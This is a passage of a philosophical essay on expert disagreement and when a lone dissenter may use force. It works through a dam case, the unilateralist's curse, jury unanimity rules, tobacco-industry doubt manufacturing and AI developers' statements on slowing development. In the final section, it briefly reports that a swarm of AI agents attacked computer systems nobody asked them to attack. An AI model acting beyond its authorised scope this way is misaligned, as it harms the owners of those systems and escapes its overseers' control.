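David Enoch objects that philosophers who defend public justification this way rely on disputed and mutually incompatible theories of knowledge, although they aim to avoid depending on controversial doctrines. He also doubts that a citizen can believe her creed is true and yet think it justifies nothing to others. He thinks she could hardly go on believing it while accepting the claims about knowledge that would give her a reason to set it aside. Collis Tahzib replies that citizens needn't all accept the same theory of knowledge, provided each accepts one of several that would support public justification. That may be enough for a society whose members can have different reasons for toleration, but the engineer needs at least one reason that holds in her own case.

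### Edenberg's three questions

Edenberg thinks that political philosophers shouldn't try to settle what disagreement does to a citizen's beliefs. She separates three questions:

- How should disagreement affect what an individual believes?
- How should it affect what she does, including how she treats those who disagree with her?
- How should a political community manage disagreement among its members?

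Deciding what to believe when equally able judges disagree may not settle what reasons people owe one another. People can reasonably want both to discover the truth about a disputed matter and to cooperate with those who get it wrong, and these aims may require different responses. On Edenberg's view, citizens owe one another shared reasons because they respect one another as free and equal, so they can agree that they owe such reasons without agreeing about conciliationism.

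In the dam case, the first two questions concern the engineer's credence and her permission to injure the operator, and the third concerns whether the valley should allow the reservoir to be filled. A town council that gave all ten estimates equal weight would get 10.5%, and might well decide that this was too dangerous. One engineer's warning could then be enough to justify a public decision against filling the reservoir, even if it didn't justify her in hurting anyone. Similarly, a government may reasonably restrict AI development because of a danger that most experts think unlikely. People who deny that private individuals may use force on the basis of a disputed forecast don't have to oppose such laws.

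Edenberg also distinguishes epistemic peers from civic peers, who are equals in moral status rather than in knowledge or judgement. She warns that if only the objections of epistemic peers mattered, people could ignore anyone they considered less able. But the engineer would still have to justify injuring the operator even if she decided that he had misread the rock because he was a poor engineer. However, the respect Edenberg has in mind includes a right to direct one's own life only as long as one doesn't harm others, and the engineers disagree about whether the operator is about to do so.

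### Private force and public authority

Nagel limited his restraint to political and social institutions that people can't escape. He thought it would be intolerable if individuals had to justify everything they did in terms that anyone could accept. But he mainly had in mind the freedom to run one's own life and to decide how to help others, which gives little support to the idea that the engineer, who holds no office, is freer than a government to harm people on the basis of her convictions. He restricted governments partly because forcing people to serve an end they can't share, without being able to justify it to them, treats them merely as means. That reason applies at least as strongly to a private assault. He also gave institutions the task of enforcing our most general claims on one another for assistance and restraint, so that individuals would not have to do it themselves.

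A public body such as a regulator can hear the operator, publish its reasons and let him appeal, and he can accept this procedure while thinking its verdict wrong. As Cohen emphasises, Nagel's later test applies to the system and not to each controversial decision made under it. The engineer has no such procedure to point to, and if she injures the operator, she accuses him, judges him and carries out the sentence herself.

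Some disputes require a public decision. Nagel notes that a state can't leave the possession of nuclear weapons to each citizen's conscience, so toleration can't resolve disagreement about them. A government likewise has to either permit or forbid filling a dangerous reservoir, and someone will object either way. But no private person has to settle the matter for everyone else by force.

In the original dam case, no public body can act in time, and most people accept that individuals may use some force in emergencies. Suppose a lorry driver is about to reverse over a child he can't see. A passer-by shouts a warning, but he insists that nobody is there, and she can stop him only by hurting him. She has no public authority and he sincerely rejects her belief, yet it seems clear that she may hurt him.

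So a permission to harm can't always require that the person acting hold an office or that the person harmed agree. But the lorry and dam cases also differ in how easily others can confirm the danger. Anyone who walked round the lorry would see the child, and the driver would probably thank the passer-by if he got out and looked. At the dam, nine competent people have already looked and seen no great danger. If the engineer stops the filling, the reservoir will stay low and people may never learn whether the dam would have burst. She would be asking the operator to bear an injury for a reason that neither he nor a court may ever be able to confirm.

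### The operator's two roles

The operator is one of the nine dissenting peers, and he is also the man the engineer would injure. His estimate is no stronger as evidence than those of the other eight, and may be a little weaker if his wish to fill the reservoir has biased it. But unlike them, he has a claim to a justification because he is the potential victim, and he would have that claim even if he knew nothing about dams.

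Suppose that the other eight agreed with the engineer, and only the man facing harm put the risk at 5%. If his disagreement were enough to protect him, then anyone who endangered others by an honest mistake, such as the lorry driver, could stop others from restraining him simply by disagreeing. The man is owed reasons that he can examine and answer, but he is not owed a veto.

Suppose instead that he is not an engineer. He has no opinion about the rock and is closing the gates because the eight have assured him that it is safe. He can no longer complain that she is acting on an estimate he rejects, but he can say that nearly everyone competent to judge whether he is dangerous thinks that he isn't. She can reply only with the reasoning that failed to convince the people he trusts. His complaint would be just as serious even if her 60% estimate were perfectly rational.

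In its most plausible form, the direct claim is that expert dissent matters because it limits what the engineer can say to the man she would injure, even if it doesn't change what she should expect to happen. But this limit probably isn't enough by itself to remove a permission to harm. She would owe the townspeople an explanation too. If she held back and the dam burst, the survivors could ask why the operator's inability to accept her reasons mattered more than the deaths she expected. The operator may also have less right to object if he is the one endangering them.

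## What rule should hold when several people could act and most would not?

Suppose eight of the engineer's colleagues are standing outside the control room with her, and any of the nine could injure the operator in time to stop him. All eight colleagues think the filling should go ahead, so they leave him alone. She disagrees and injures him. Their judgements did nothing to protect him, because his safety depended entirely on the most alarmed person in the group.

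In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the following problem. When each of several well-meaning people may act on private judgement, the action will happen more often than it should. In one of their invented examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. One of their real examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

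### Why the most mistaken person decides

In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, an act has a true value, which is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it and acts if their estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of zero, so nobody is biased towards acting or holding back.

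Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should act. A person goes wrong only if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, she correctly holds back. If N people could act, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one acts wrongly is whatever remains:

1 − 0.841^N

| People who could act | Chance that at least one acts wrongly |
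|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Each of the twenty people is as good a judge as the one person in the first row. The average of their estimates would probably be close to −1, but the highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

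Fewer people misjudge worse acts, but a large enough group will probably still include someone who does. If an act's true value is −3, one person wrongly acts about once in 740 cases, but among a thousand people the chance that at least one does is 74%. Many thousands of people have opinions about the dangers of AI. A rule that let each of them harm others on private judgement would let the most alarmed person decide.

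These figures hold only if the errors are independent. People who fear an AI catastrophe often learn from one another, so the curse is probably weaker among them than the table shows, but it would disappear only if they all made exactly the same mistakes.

The curse also arises when any one person can block something. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the dead god Baldr may return only if everything weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the others support. The engineer would block the filling by injuring the operator. If her colleagues are right that the valley needs the water and the dam will hold, she would be like a member that misjudges a good resolution and vetoes it.

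### Three ways to restrain the most alarmed person

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. It applies to someone who wants to serve the common good and is one of several people who could each do or block something alone. She should reduce her likelihood of doing so to a level that could be expected in advance to lift the curse. They describe three ways to follow this principle, which differ in what she must believe.

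The simplest rule is to share evidence and arguments until people change their beliefs and agree. The ten engineers have tried this and still disagree, which Bostrom and colleagues expect to happen often.

Another rule is for each person to correct her own estimate. Careful bidders offer less than they think an item is worth, because winning would suggest that they had overestimated it. Likewise, someone who could act alone should ask what the act would be worth if everybody else's estimate were lower than hers, since her decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues work through an example in which the true values of possible acts and the errors in people's estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, she should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four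 could, above 1.

A person can make this correction without knowing what anyone else thinks, although the engineer does know. She would have to treat her 60% as the most alarming of ten estimates and lower it before deciding what to do, so this method supports only the indirect claim.

Under the remaining method, everyone keeps her own opinion but follows a rule about who decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this moral deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, because tall people are no more likely than others to overestimate the value of acting. More sensibly, people could defer to existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote among those able to act and abide by the result. If they can't communicate, each could act only if she thinks a majority would vote for it. A large group of American microbiologists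 did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers together. They kept to the agreement until a conference the next year produced guidelines.

The model also shows how much would be lost by using a voting rule. The table below applies three rules to five people, first for an act that would do harm and then for one that would do an equal amount of good.

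| Rule | Act with a value of −1 goes ahead | Act with a value of +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| A majority must favour it | 3% | 97% |
| All five must favour it | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting prevents nearly all the harmful acts and blocks few good ones. Requiring unanimity prevents even more harm but stops over half the good acts, because any one person can block them by mistake. Majority voting does less well if most voters share an error, as they would if the engineers who put the risk at 5% had all used the same faulty program.

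A defender of the direct claim can appeal to moral deference. The engineer could rationally remain 60% confident and still accept a rule that she would have wanted before she knew whether she would be the one to misread the rock. Her colleagues' votes would then remove her permission without changing her belief. The rule would not apply to an engineer who was the only person able to act, because she would have nobody to share the decision with.

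But this last point also limits the argument. The curse depends on how many people could act, while the direct claim is about how many disagree. If all nine dissenters were in another city and only the engineer could reach the operator, their dissent would be just as strong, but the curse would not arise unless she counted herself among all the people who face such choices elsewhere.

Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to people who can't act, such as competent judges or everyone the act would affect. They note that some people can't act only because they thought the act was a bad idea and never acquired the means, so leaving them out would favour those who want to go ahead. But it seems unfair to count the vote of someone who intends to ignore the result. They leave open who should vote, which could decide the outcome at the dam. The engineers would vote nine to one against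 injuring the operator, but the townspeople might vote for it if they heard all ten estimates, since they are the ones who would drown.

The support of others, even a large majority, is at most one of several requirements for the injury to be permissible. The model measures only an act's contribution to the common good, not whether it violates anyone's rights. If the dam would hold, the operator is harmless, and he would have the same complaint against a thousand people who voted to injure him as against the engineer acting alone.

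### Has acting alone usually done good?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many people we now admire acted alone against the wishes of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the others cleared to read them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have gone against it. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), even acknowledges that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this "embarrassing".

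They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also suggest that people may once have deferred too much to authority, and that the curse happened to offset this. The draft adds that humanity may have been lucky, because the many risks people took for science amounted to one large gamble that succeeded.

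If the explanation is that lone actors were lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If it is that the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people are still too deferential, adopting the principle could make things worse. Another concern in the draft is that the principle would help already powerful groups hold together. For example, if the bosses of a criminal cartel all followed it, none would break away.

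*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the list of people who did good by acting alone. It argues that tribal loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage independent action, so a general principle of conformity would hold back progress. On this view, anyone who wants to stop an act should point to the specific harm it would do.

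A list of heroes can't show how lone actors have done on average, since someone else could list people like Austin. Still, the essay is probably right that many societies have had too little independent action of certain kinds. The engineer needs to know whether these kinds include harming people.

Ellsberg disclosed information, Semmelweis tried to persuade doctors to wash their hands, and Schindler and Tubman rescued people. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm, and so avoided setting off violence on doubtful evidence. None of these people is famous for injuring someone because of a forecast that equally able judges rejected. Many of us also admire those who take up arms against a regime that is murdering people, but they can point to murders that have already happened, while the engineer has only her disputed estimate.

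One commenter on the essay could think of only one kind of earlier technology that let individuals change the world alone, which was weapons used for assassination. In every case the commenter remembered, it seemed that it would have been better if the victim had lived. This is one person's impression, but neither the essay nor its other commenters offer a counterexample.

There is also a reason to treat disclosure differently from injury. Another commenter points out that writing has no effect until its readers agree with it. If the engineer publishes her calculations, other people can check them and decide what to do, so they need not repeat her error. This isn't true of all disclosures. Bostrom and colleagues' examples of the curse include a scientist who reveals the existence of an airborne form of HIV and a magazine that worked out and printed how the hydrogen bomb works. But a report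 on the strength of some rock doesn't give anyone a weapon. A commenter's phrase "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" sums up the sensible policy.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already controls the curse in most areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should pass it on for testing even if it may have side effects, because later tests exist to detect them. Countries share information and estimates when they negotiate about pollution. Armstrong thinks individuals need to worry about the curse mainly where such safeguards are missing. He names rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI belongs to all three. A large technology company should therefore not rely on its own first judgement when deciding whether to release an invention to a huge number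 of people at once.

His argument gives the engineer no more freedom to injure the operator. If a chemist is wrong, somebody can catch the mistake by checking the drug before patients take it, but an assault harms its victim before anyone has checked the attacker's reasoning. Society's safeguard against private violence is the law, which makes only a narrow exception for emergencies. If Bostrom and colleagues are right that people should defer to institutions that restrain lone actors, this is one of the clearest cases for deferring.

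### Why one juror can stop a conviction

When a criminal jury must be unanimous, one juror can protect a defendant whom the other eleven would convict. The lone dissenter outside the control room has the opposite power, since any one of the nine people there can injure a man whom the other eight would leave alone. The jury's rule resembles the last row of the table of voting rules, which has the lowest rate of wrongful acts and by far the highest rate of missed good acts.

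Lee (2018), in *Reasonable Doubt and Disagreement*, asks whether the unanimity rule follows from the requirement to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He argues that it does on questions of fact, provided that the equal weight view is correct. Suppose "beyond reasonable doubt" means at least 90% confident. Ten jurors are 97% confident that the defendant committed the crime, and two are only 30% confident. If they regard one another as peers and take a straight average, they get

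(10 × 97 + 2 × 30) / 12 = 85.8%

All twelve should then be about 86% confident and vote to acquit, though ten of them would have convicted if they had ignored the others.

The result depends on the figures. With only one dissenter at 30%, the average would be about 91%, and all twelve should convict. They should also convict with two dissenters if the standard is 85%, as in some of Lee's examples. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 94%, which is also enough to convict. Equal weight therefore doesn't imply that every dissent creates a reasonable doubt, unless the standard is extremely strict.

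Lee's case for unanimity needs a further step, which Levenbook's 2018 review in Jotwell sets out. Jurors who all adopted the average would always agree, so it would hardly matter whether the law required unanimity. But real jurors often stick to their own opinions or refuse to regard a dissenter as a peer. If the ten confident jurors stay 97% confident and the law accepts ten votes, they will convict, even though they should all have dropped to 86%. A unanimity rule prevents this, making juries behave more as they would if their members were more rational, and it errs on the side of sparing innocent people.

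Lee makes an exception for moral questions. Jurors often have to decide whether a defendant was "reckless" or a killing "heinous", and people disagree about this so often that giving each juror's view equal weight would lead to many acquittals. He also thinks a jury should express the conscience of the community, which it can't do if jurors give up their moral judgements whenever someone disagrees. Levenbook doubts that he has explained why conscience should be exempt. She suggests that if moral questions require special skill, twelve jurors will rarely be peers. If moral questions depend on social norms, she suggests, those norms may be too vague to settle the case, and a majority might have to decide it.

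The exception is of little use to the engineer because her main dispute with her colleagues is factual. She may be entitled to her own view of whether a careful man can be liable, but nobody has asked her to speak for the community, as a court asks jurors to do.

Lee's argument also works by changing what jurors believe, so it supports the indirect claim. A different account of reasonable doubt better supports the direct claim. According to *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors*, a juror should consider both her own confidence in the defendant's guilt and other levels of confidence that she finds reasonable but doesn't share. If someone could start from different but reasonable assumptions, look at the same evidence and still doubt the defendant's guilt, the juror should acquit, even if she is 97% confident that the defendant is guilty.

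In the dam case, the engineer's 60% confidence would be too low to convict anyone, even if her colleagues agreed with her. If she were instead rationally 97% confident that the dam would burst, but accepted that the 5% estimate was reasonable too, the standard of a criminal trial would require her to treat the operator as harmless. The lower estimate would protect him because it is reasonable, and it might be reasonable even if nobody held it. But nine actual dissenters are good evidence that a competent person could read the rock so differently, which an engineer whom nobody opposed might not realise.

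### Does the law take disagreement seriously enough?

Stein (2018), in *Law and the Epistemology of Disagreements*, thinks courts often ignore what disagreement shows about the reliability of a verdict. Twelve jurors may convict a man of robbing a bank although six believe only the cashier and the other six believe only a passer-by. All twelve think he is guilty, but half of them reject each witness's account, and Stein thinks this should arguably prevent a conviction. He also objects when appeal judges decide by two votes to one that a trial error was harmless "beyond a reasonable doubt", since the third judge evidently has a doubt. And he thinks a precedent set by five Supreme Court justices against four should be easier to reconsider than one with broader support, at least if the justices disagreed about a matter of fact.

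Stein's view of lone dissenters is less clear. He says that if eleven jurors want to convict and one sincerely believes the defendant's alibi, there is a reasonable doubt and the jury should acquit. But he also says that if ten jurors believe a witness and two don't, the two arguably fail to create a reasonable doubt because so many of their peers rejected their opinion. It is hard to see why one dissenter should count for more than two.

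The criticism also applies to judges' views about what the law is. Houghton (2025), in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*, argues that when legal experts are about equally divided, a judge should suspend belief about the correct answer and use discretion to decide the case. Unlike the engineer, a judge holds an office that requires her to decide.

In *Eleven Angry Men*, Littlejohn denies that the theory of knowledge gives any support to unanimity. He compares two juries and assumes that a juror believes the defendant guilty if she is at least 90% confident.

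| Jury | Confidence in guilt | Average | Can it convict under a unanimity rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All twelve at 90% | 90% | Yes |
| B | Eleven at 95%, one at 80% | 93.75% | No |

Jury B has less doubt in total than Jury A, but only Jury A can convict. If the rule is meant to limit the risk of punishing an innocent person, it gets these two cases the wrong way round. Littlejohn adds that a prosecutor can retry a defendant with the same evidence after a jury fails to agree. If the next twelve jurors all vote to convict, the law treats the defendant's guilt as proved, however many doubts earlier jurors had. Littlejohn grants that requiring unanimity leads to fewer wrongful convictions, but it also lets more guilty people go free, and he thinks the rule balances these two errors badly. He concludes that any good argument for unanimity must come from outside epistemology.

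Littlejohn is right about his two juries, and Lee could partly agree, since the members of Jury B would all move to 93.75% confidence if they gave one another's judgments equal weight. If jurors could report their confidence honestly and precisely, a rule that measured the jury's total doubt would be more accurate than one that counted votes. They probably can't, so there may be practical reasons to require unanimity. For example, a majority has to listen to a minority it can't outvote. One might also think that the state owes a person it punishes a case strong enough to convince everyone who judged it. Both reasons concern fair treatment and good procedure, as Littlejohn's conclusion requires.

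None of this would help the engineer at the dam. The dissenter in Jury B nearly agrees with the others, but the engineer's nine colleagues each think the dam is very unlikely to burst. A rule based on total doubt would stop her just as a unanimity rule would.

### What changes when the threat is urgent

A jury that can't agree doesn't have to harm anyone, but in most of the United States it can't acquit either. Povilonis (2026), in *Nonunanimous Acquittals*, explains that forty-nine states require juries in serious criminal cases to be unanimous both to convict and to acquit. If the jurors remain divided, the judge declares a mistrial, and the prosecutor may try the defendant again. Still, a juror can always refuse to convict, and the law can usually wait for another trial because the crime is in the past and a delay doesn't make it worse.

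If the engineers can't agree, the reservoir fills, and this affects how much confidence one should require. William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, confident. If letting a real threat go ahead is instead ten times as bad as injuring a harmless man, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Even if the engineer averaged her estimate with those of all nine colleagues, she would be at 10.5%, still above this threshold.

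So the standard of proof in criminal trials doesn't automatically apply to defence against an urgent threat. But a 9% standard is too low. It would let people injure others over fears ten times as likely to be false as true, and most of those they injured would have threatened nobody.

Stein's discussion of surgeons suggests a different way to allow for urgency. When two equally good surgeons disagree about how to operate on a patient, Stein thinks each may keep her opinion but should become less confident in it. If leaving the patient untreated would be bad for him, the surgeon should operate as she thinks best, but if it would do little harm, she may have good reason to wait. More generally, Stein thinks people who disagree with a peer should compare how bad each possible mistake would be, without weighting the mistakes by their own disputed estimates of how likely each one is.

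This is reasonable advice for a surgeon, because the operation is meant to help the same patient who bears its risk. At the dam, the operator would be injured for other people's benefit. Ignoring the probabilities would also make the engineer's permission far too broad. A town drowning is so much worse than one man being injured that she would have to injure him even if she put the risk at 6% and her colleagues put it at 5%.

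Even in an emergency, a sensible rule would count the judgements of people who have examined the danger and ignore the inaction of people who haven't. Suppose several people could stop a lorry driver who is about to reverse over a child, but only one of them tries. If the rest haven't looked behind the lorry, their failure to act is no evidence about whether the child is there, and she needn't wait for them to agree. But if nine of them have walked round the lorry and tell her that there is no child, she should look again before she hurts the driver.

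The rule would also require more agreement when there is more time to seek it. People deciding what to do about AI can hold hearings, commission tests and revisit the question when the evidence changes, so they can insist on a public decision before anyone uses force. The engineers have no time for this, and if they must follow the majority and the majority is wrong, the town will lose its only chance.

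## Does restraint protect people who impose real danger?

If disagreement among experts protects someone from interference, people who endanger others have a reason to produce it. The operator gains little by disagreeing with the engineer himself, just as the lorry driver couldn't protect himself by insisting that there was no child behind him. But suppose the other eight engineers put the risk at 5% because his company pays them. If their dissent removes the first engineer's permission to injure him, he has bought that protection with consultancy fees. People who pose a threat could then block interference by paying for dissent, and this would be easiest for those who are rich and unscrupulous.

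Conciliationists can answer that engineers who would say 5% about any dam give her no evidence about this one, so she has no reason to lower her estimate. The direct claim needs a separate answer, because under it dissent can remove a permission without changing her estimate. Bought opinions still don't count if dissent matters as evidence about her own reliability. But if it matters because she should abide by a vote, someone has to decide which votes are genuine.

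### How the tobacco industry produced doubt

SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes a 1969 document from the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, which discussed putting defensive text into advertisements. The document contains the line "Doubt is our product" and calls doubt the best way to compete with the evidence on smoking and disease in the public's mind. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor says the wider effort to obscure the link between smoking and cancer went on for half a century.

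Some of this effort involved research. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of papers, based on the industry's internal documents, that covered topics including its manipulation of scientific work inside and outside the companies. Another paper in the series, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined how industry lawyers helped select research projects. A scientist whose project they chose could have been honest and competent. Someone who wants to create doubt can look for sincere researchers whose questions happen to suit him instead of bribing people to lie.

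Proctor says the companies later also used the controversy to defend themselves when smokers sued. They argued that everyone had always known about the danger but nobody had proof, so smokers had only themselves to blame. The operator could similarly cite his eight colleagues while the water rises, then say after a flood that the townspeople had heard the engineer's warning and chosen to stay.

This history is a strong reason not to let dissent block public action. If a government waits until no expert disagrees, an industry has a strong incentive to make sure at least one does. But warnings, taxes, lawsuits and the release of internal files don't require private force, so a person can support all of them while the evidence is still disputed and also think that dissent should count heavily against private violence.

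### Which dissent should count?

One could ignore dissenters who don't believe what they say, but it is hard to find out who they are. An Encyclopedia.com entry, *Documents*, recounts that in 1994 the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies testified under oath that they believed the evidence linking smoking to disease was inconclusive. Less than a month later, a box of several thousand confidential pages, including reports of internal studies, reached a university in San Francisco. One of the leaked papers, which PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces, is a 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel summarised the US Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking. Outsiders waited some thirty years to read it. The UCSF Library now hosts 14 million industry documents, but the engineer has no such archive. She would have to guess at her colleagues' motives, and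 the more obvious the danger seems to her, the harder she will find it to believe that anyone honestly denies it.

Independence is easier to check. The engineer could ignore anyone the operator pays. She would often be right to give their judgments less weight, but excluding them would discard a lot of good evidence, because the people who know most about a project usually work on it. In AI, the rule would also exclude many who are worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

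A critic can also find an interest behind almost any opinion, so disqualifying everyone who has a motive would leave hardly anyone to consult. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a hostile opinion column, suggests that limits might protect established firms from new competitors. It also says, of a former researcher who issued warnings, that alarm about AI has become a route to celebrity. So developers who play down the danger have a financial motive, and apparently so do those who stress it.

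A competence test would exclude a hired chemist who gives opinions about rock. But, as with Elga's argument about peers, a confident person can easily take others' disagreement as proof of their incompetence. Past predictions seem a fairer test, though people can misuse them too. The Blaze treats OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, as a false alarm that should make us sceptical of later warnings. The decision is only weak evidence about the judgement of those involved, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, and anyone who warns about a technology early will probably have a few false alarms in their past.

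The best test is whether an opinion survives open examination. A dissenter would have to publish her reasoning, disclose who paid for it and answer objections from people who don't work for either side. Her sincerity then matters less, because a bad argument fails whether or not she believes it. Applying this test would have exposed a research programme that concealed how it chose its projects. It is also the hardest test for the engineer to apply in her own favour, provided that someone else does the examining.

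Examining dissenters also has drawbacks. It takes time, and someone who profits from delay can always ask for one more study. An honest engineer may be unable to put all her reasons into words. In an emergency, the only person available to examine the dissenters may be the one who wants to act against their advice, and if she declares that their arguments have failed, she is only repeating that she disagrees with them.

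Even a successful challenge may not help her much. Suppose she finds contracts proving that seven of the nine were paid to say 5%. Two honest colleagues still disagree with her, and the straight average of the three remaining estimates is (60 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 23%. She would have to discredit all nine to be in the same position as an unopposed engineer.

The safest rule for private harm is therefore to count apparently competent dissent unless there is evidence against it that a neutral person would accept, such as the contracts. Under this rule, a clever fraud that nobody has exposed would still protect the operator, and the town might drown. Criminal courts accept a similar risk. A false alibi can free a guilty man, and the law responds with cross-examination and penalties for perjury, not by letting a neighbour who saw through the alibi punish him. The comparison is weaker in the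 dam case, because nobody can cross-examine the engineers before the water rises, but the alternative is to let each person who is sure of a danger decide which of her critics are frauds.

### Does caution forbid the operator to fill the reservoir?

The operator is about to endanger a thousand people because of a belief that an equally able judge rejects. If Matheson's Moral Caution principle restrains the engineer in an ordinary valley, it should restrain the operator too. It would forbid him to fill the reservoir if he should at least suspend judgement about whether that is seriously wrong, and knows that some alternative is permissible.

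The operator might say that he needn't suspend judgement, because the engineer is outnumbered. Matheson thinks that when one peer differs from nine others, it is reasonable to assume that the one is mistaken. The operator may therefore be entitled to keep his 5% estimate. But 5% is already a large risk to impose on a town, since it means 50 expected deaths. Even if all ten engineers agreed on that figure, he would have some reason to think that filling the reservoir might be seriously wrong. The engineer's dissent makes the operator's position worse, but the main problem is the 5% risk itself.

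His better defence is that people also die if he refrains. Suppose people in the valley are dying because the water shortage has left them with contaminated wells. If it might be seriously wrong to leave them without clean water, he doesn't know that he may keep the gates open. Matheson's principle then doesn't settle what he should do, as in the case of animal research into cancer. Matheson sees this as an advantage over the precautionary principle, which critics say can cause more harm than it prevents.

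However, the operator can't infer that he may go ahead. He needs only one permissible alternative, and he has more than the engineer does. She has no time because he intends to close the gates today, but he could wait a month and drill new cores.

Suppose the new cores would detect 80% of weak foundations and would never make a sound one appear weak, and that he would leave the reservoir empty if they showed a weakness.

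| Chance that the dam will burst | Expected deaths if he fills it today | Expected deaths that a month of tests would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (his estimate) | 50 | 40 |
| 10.5% (average of all ten) | 105 | 84 |
| 60% (her estimate) | 600 | 480 |

Even by his own estimate, he should wait unless the shortage would kill at least 40 people during that month. If it would kill two, he can't defend filling the reservoir today by pointing out that people will die if he waits.

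The same reasoning limits what the engineer can demand. If the cores reveal no weakness, his estimate should fall to about 1%, and hers to about 23%. She will still object, but by his estimate a second month of equally good tests would prevent only about eight deaths. If the shortage were killing ten people a month, he could reasonably stop testing and fill the reservoir. His duty of caution requires him to keep investigating only while the expected benefit outweighs the harm of delay, so he doesn't have to wait until she agrees.

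He may say that a death from dirty water is as bad as a death in a flood, and the calculation does count them equally. But many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. He should take that view seriously when he considers endangering the town, just as the engineer had to when she considered injuring him.

### What AI developers say about slowing down

Several developers now say that AI development is moving too fast. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with an accelerator and no brake. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm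 of AI agents had that summer attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as agreeing with him.

These developers also make the operator's argument that people will die if they refrain. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable because of these benefits, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he thinks it can be built safely. He adds that his company would stop if it came to believe that it could not be built safely.

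The online essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) goes further, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, since "if no one builds it, everyone dies". wolajacy claims that current progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause might mean losing the technology for good.

This would be a serious objection if a pause were permanent. But Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a man on fire refusing to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She is probably right that a technology with such large benefits would attract investors again, though their return might take much longer than a planned pause.

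The harm from a shorter delay is easier to estimate. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is 10% might well expect a year of good safety research to achieve that. But for someone who thinks the risk is 0.5%, even removing it entirely would save fewer lives than the delay lost.

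A delay, like the operator's month, is useful only if people can learn something from it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, since the danger depends on how carefully companies build it. In this respect, a developer has more choices than the operator, who can't strengthen the rock by filling the reservoir carefully.

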